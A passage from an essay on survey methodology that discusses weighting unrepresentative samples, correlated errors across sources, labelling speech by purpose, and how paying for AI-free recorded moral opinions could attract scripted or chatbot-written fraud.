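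Pew Research Center's later comparison, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, used six samples of about 5,000 people and weighted them all the same way. The opt-in samples were wrong by an average of 5.8 percentage points, while panels recruited from random addresses were wrong by 2.6.

Weighting has sometimes done much better. *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample* (Pollard, Robbins and Griswold, 2026) compared 822 Twitter users with a random sample of 1,972 people. The Twitter users were younger, better educated and more liberal. The researchers estimated how likely people with given traits were to be in the Twitter sample, and gave more weight to those who were unlikely to be there. This reconciled the two samples on 25 of 27 political attitudes. The traits included psychological traits, use of technology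 and political ideology, which is closely related to many of those attitudes. However, the random sample was also a survey and may have had errors of its own.

Another success came from a survey of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. They were 93% male, and only 1% were 65 or older, yet after adjustment their answers came closer to the national result than an average of ordinary polls. Mercer explains that the researchers knew each person's party, which is a very good predictor of their vote, and knew from an exit poll at the previous election how many voters each party had. With about 345,000 participants, even the 1% aged 65 or older came to about 3,400 people.

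Spoken sources of moral views seldom have these advantages. Nobody asks a witness or someone at a public meeting about their religion before they speak, and no exit poll shows how many people think early release is unjust. *Making Online Polls More Accurate (2025)*, a review of the methods, concludes that a large opt-in sample also needs to be "rich", meaning it contains strong predictors of the answers. For spoken sources, this would mean giving speakers a short questionnaire about their age, education, religion and politics, and asking the same questions in a survey of the whole population.

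Unrepresentative samples may need less correction when researchers want to compare groups than when they want a national percentage. Rohr, Silber and Felderer found that opt-in samples were clearly less accurate than random ones for estimating single percentages, but that the difference was smaller for relationships between answers. Unrepresentative recordings might therefore show fairly well whether religious people are more forgiving than others, even if they give an inaccurate picture of how forgiving the public is.

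### Weighting can magnify AI errors

Weighting corrects for who is in a sample but assumes that their answers are genuine. Sen and Lahiri point out in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* that methods for reducing selection bias are reliable only if the answers are accurate. The typed survey's respondents already match the population, so weighting would not reduce the 9-point error from the chatbot.

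Weighting the recordings could make a small amount of AI writing distort the result more. Suppose 6 of the 30 speakers from group B read out a chatbot's opinion, and this raises support for the policy among those six from 40% to 80%. Overall support then rises by 2.4 points before weighting and by 4.8 points after, because weighting counts each of them twice.

False answers tend to be more common in hard-to-reach groups. In Pew Research Center's opt-in samples, 8% of all adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, which suggests they were not answering honestly. The share was 15% among adults under 30 and 19% among Hispanic adults, compared with 1% to 2% in the randomly recruited panels. Some of these people had probably lied about their age or ethnicity too. Researchers who give extra weight to a scarce group should therefore check its members most carefully.

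### Combining sources with different gaps

Researchers can rely less on weights by combining recordings from several settings that miss different people. Suppose a researcher also has recordings from 100 callers to a radio programme, 20 from group A and 80 from group B. Support among the callers alone is 45%, which is 5 points too low. Adding the 100 speakers from the meetings gives a sample of 90 from group A and 110 from group B, with 51.25% support. Weighting then corrects the small remaining imbalance with little loss of precision, leaving an effective sample size of 198 out of 200. Weighted separately, the meetings and the callers would have effective sample sizes of 70 and 80.

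Legislators are richer than the public and criminal defendants are poorer, so samples of speech from parliaments and criminal courts are skewed by income in opposite directions. But legislators and defendants differ in much more than income. Combining the two sources corrects the sample only if people from the same group would say similar things in both places.

Agreement between only two sources is weak evidence that a result is right. If errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, two independent sources would err in the same direction half the time. In the example, support is 59% in the typed survey, which contains AI writing, and 57.5% in the meetings, which don't. Both figures are wrong, for unrelated reasons that happen to push in the same direction, so a researcher who trusted their agreement would wrongly conclude that support is a little under 60%.

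Agreement among many sources is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. If five sources are each typically off by 7.5 points, their average is typically off by about 3.4 points when the errors are independent, but by about 5.8 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Polls in the 2020 US presidential election shared an error. Verasight, a survey company, reports that all 81 randomly selected samples it examined overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. This would have been practically impossible if each had been equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others. SSRS, another polling company, describes the common explanation that Donald Trump's supporters were less likely to respond than other people of the same age, education and so on. *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares* found evidence of this in the American National Election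 Study, a major academic survey, where Trump's supporters were less likely to take part and less likely to finish if they did.

Spoken sources may also all miss the same people. The people who wore recorders, joined citizens' assemblies and gave interviews had all agreed to let researchers listen to them. If people who distrust researchers are also harsher about crime, all three sources will make the public seem too lenient, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Speakers in all three settings may also have picked up the same argument from the same chatbot.

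To judge whether errors are independent, researchers can check what the sources have in common, such as recruitment methods or transcription software. They can also include a question with a known answer, such as whether the speaker voted. All three of Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panels overestimated 2020 turnout by 8 or 9 points, so all three evidently had too many politically active people, even though they were accurate on most other questions.

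### Persuading, pleading and confiding

The same person may say different things about early release to different audiences. A woman whose father is in prison might ask a judge for mercy because he is frail and sorry. At a public meeting, she might argue that old prisoners are expensive and rarely reoffend, because she expects that to persuade more people. She might admit to her sister that he deserved his sentence and that she dreads having to look after him.

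These statements could all be honest. Each has a different purpose and leaves out something that doesn't serve it. If a researcher pooled them without labels, they would seem to come from three people, or from one confused person.

Pooling speech without labels can also create false trends. Suppose 90% of speakers in court support early release for the prisoner concerned, compared with 40% of speakers in debates on the policy. If a collection contains 20% court speech one year and 60% the next, measured support will rise from 50% to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by education or age would not remove this rise, because it comes from a change in the mix of purposes for which people were speaking.

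Each statement therefore needs a label recording its setting, the speaker's aim, the audience and what the speaker stood to gain. The label should also give the exact question or proposal, since someone can want mercy for one prisoner but oppose it as a general policy. With these labels, researchers can compare pleas with other pleas, or look for judgments that people make whatever their purpose. Developers can choose whether a model should learn how people argue in public or how they talk to someone they trust.

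### What happens when AI-free speech becomes valuable

A setting may be free of AI partly because people gain little from using it there. That could change if companies begin to pay for recordings of unscripted moral speech. No one seems to have studied a market for AI-free speech, but paid surveys suggest what might happen.

*Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble*, an article from the US research organisation NORC, warns that payment attracts people who want the money without doing the work. They can cheat without AI. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors charged eight people over $10 million of fraudulent survey data. The prosecutors said that between 2014 and 2024 a survey company's leaders recruited people they called "ants", who posed as genuine respondents for a small fee. AI makes such fraud cheaper. Langer also cites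 a 2026 study that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases on most of the survey panels it tested, and in 41% on one.

Suppose a company offers $5 for every two-minute recording of a moral opinion. Someone who thinks about each question might record six an hour and earn $30, while someone who reads out chatbot scripts could record twenty and earn $100. If scripts made up 20% of the statements from each group in the invented example, the weighted result would rise from 50% to 56%. The company would probably trust that result more than a survey with the same amount of AI writing, because it had paid for speech that was supposed to contain none.

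Checking for signs of spontaneity would help only for a while. If buyers rejected recordings without hesitations and restarts, sellers would ask chatbots to write some into the script. Training models on unscripted speech could also make them better at imitating it and later recordings harder to check.

Public settings face a similar risk even if nobody pays the speakers. If campaign groups knew that developers trained chatbots on transcripts of citizens' assemblies, they would have a reason to send members scripts and get the same argument into as many assemblies as possible. They could write those scripts with AI, and a developer might mistake the repetition for widespread agreement.

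Refusing to pay anyone would make the sample less representative, because people who can't afford to lose a day's wages would stay away. How buyers recruit and pay probably matters more than whether they pay. Panels that recruit from random addresses commonly reward their members too, yet Pew Research Center found that few of those members answered "yes" to everything. A buyer could likewise invite randomly chosen people to talk in person and pay them a flat fee, regardless of what or how much they say. Participants would then have little reason to bring a script, but each recording would cost far more than one gathered through an open offer on a website.
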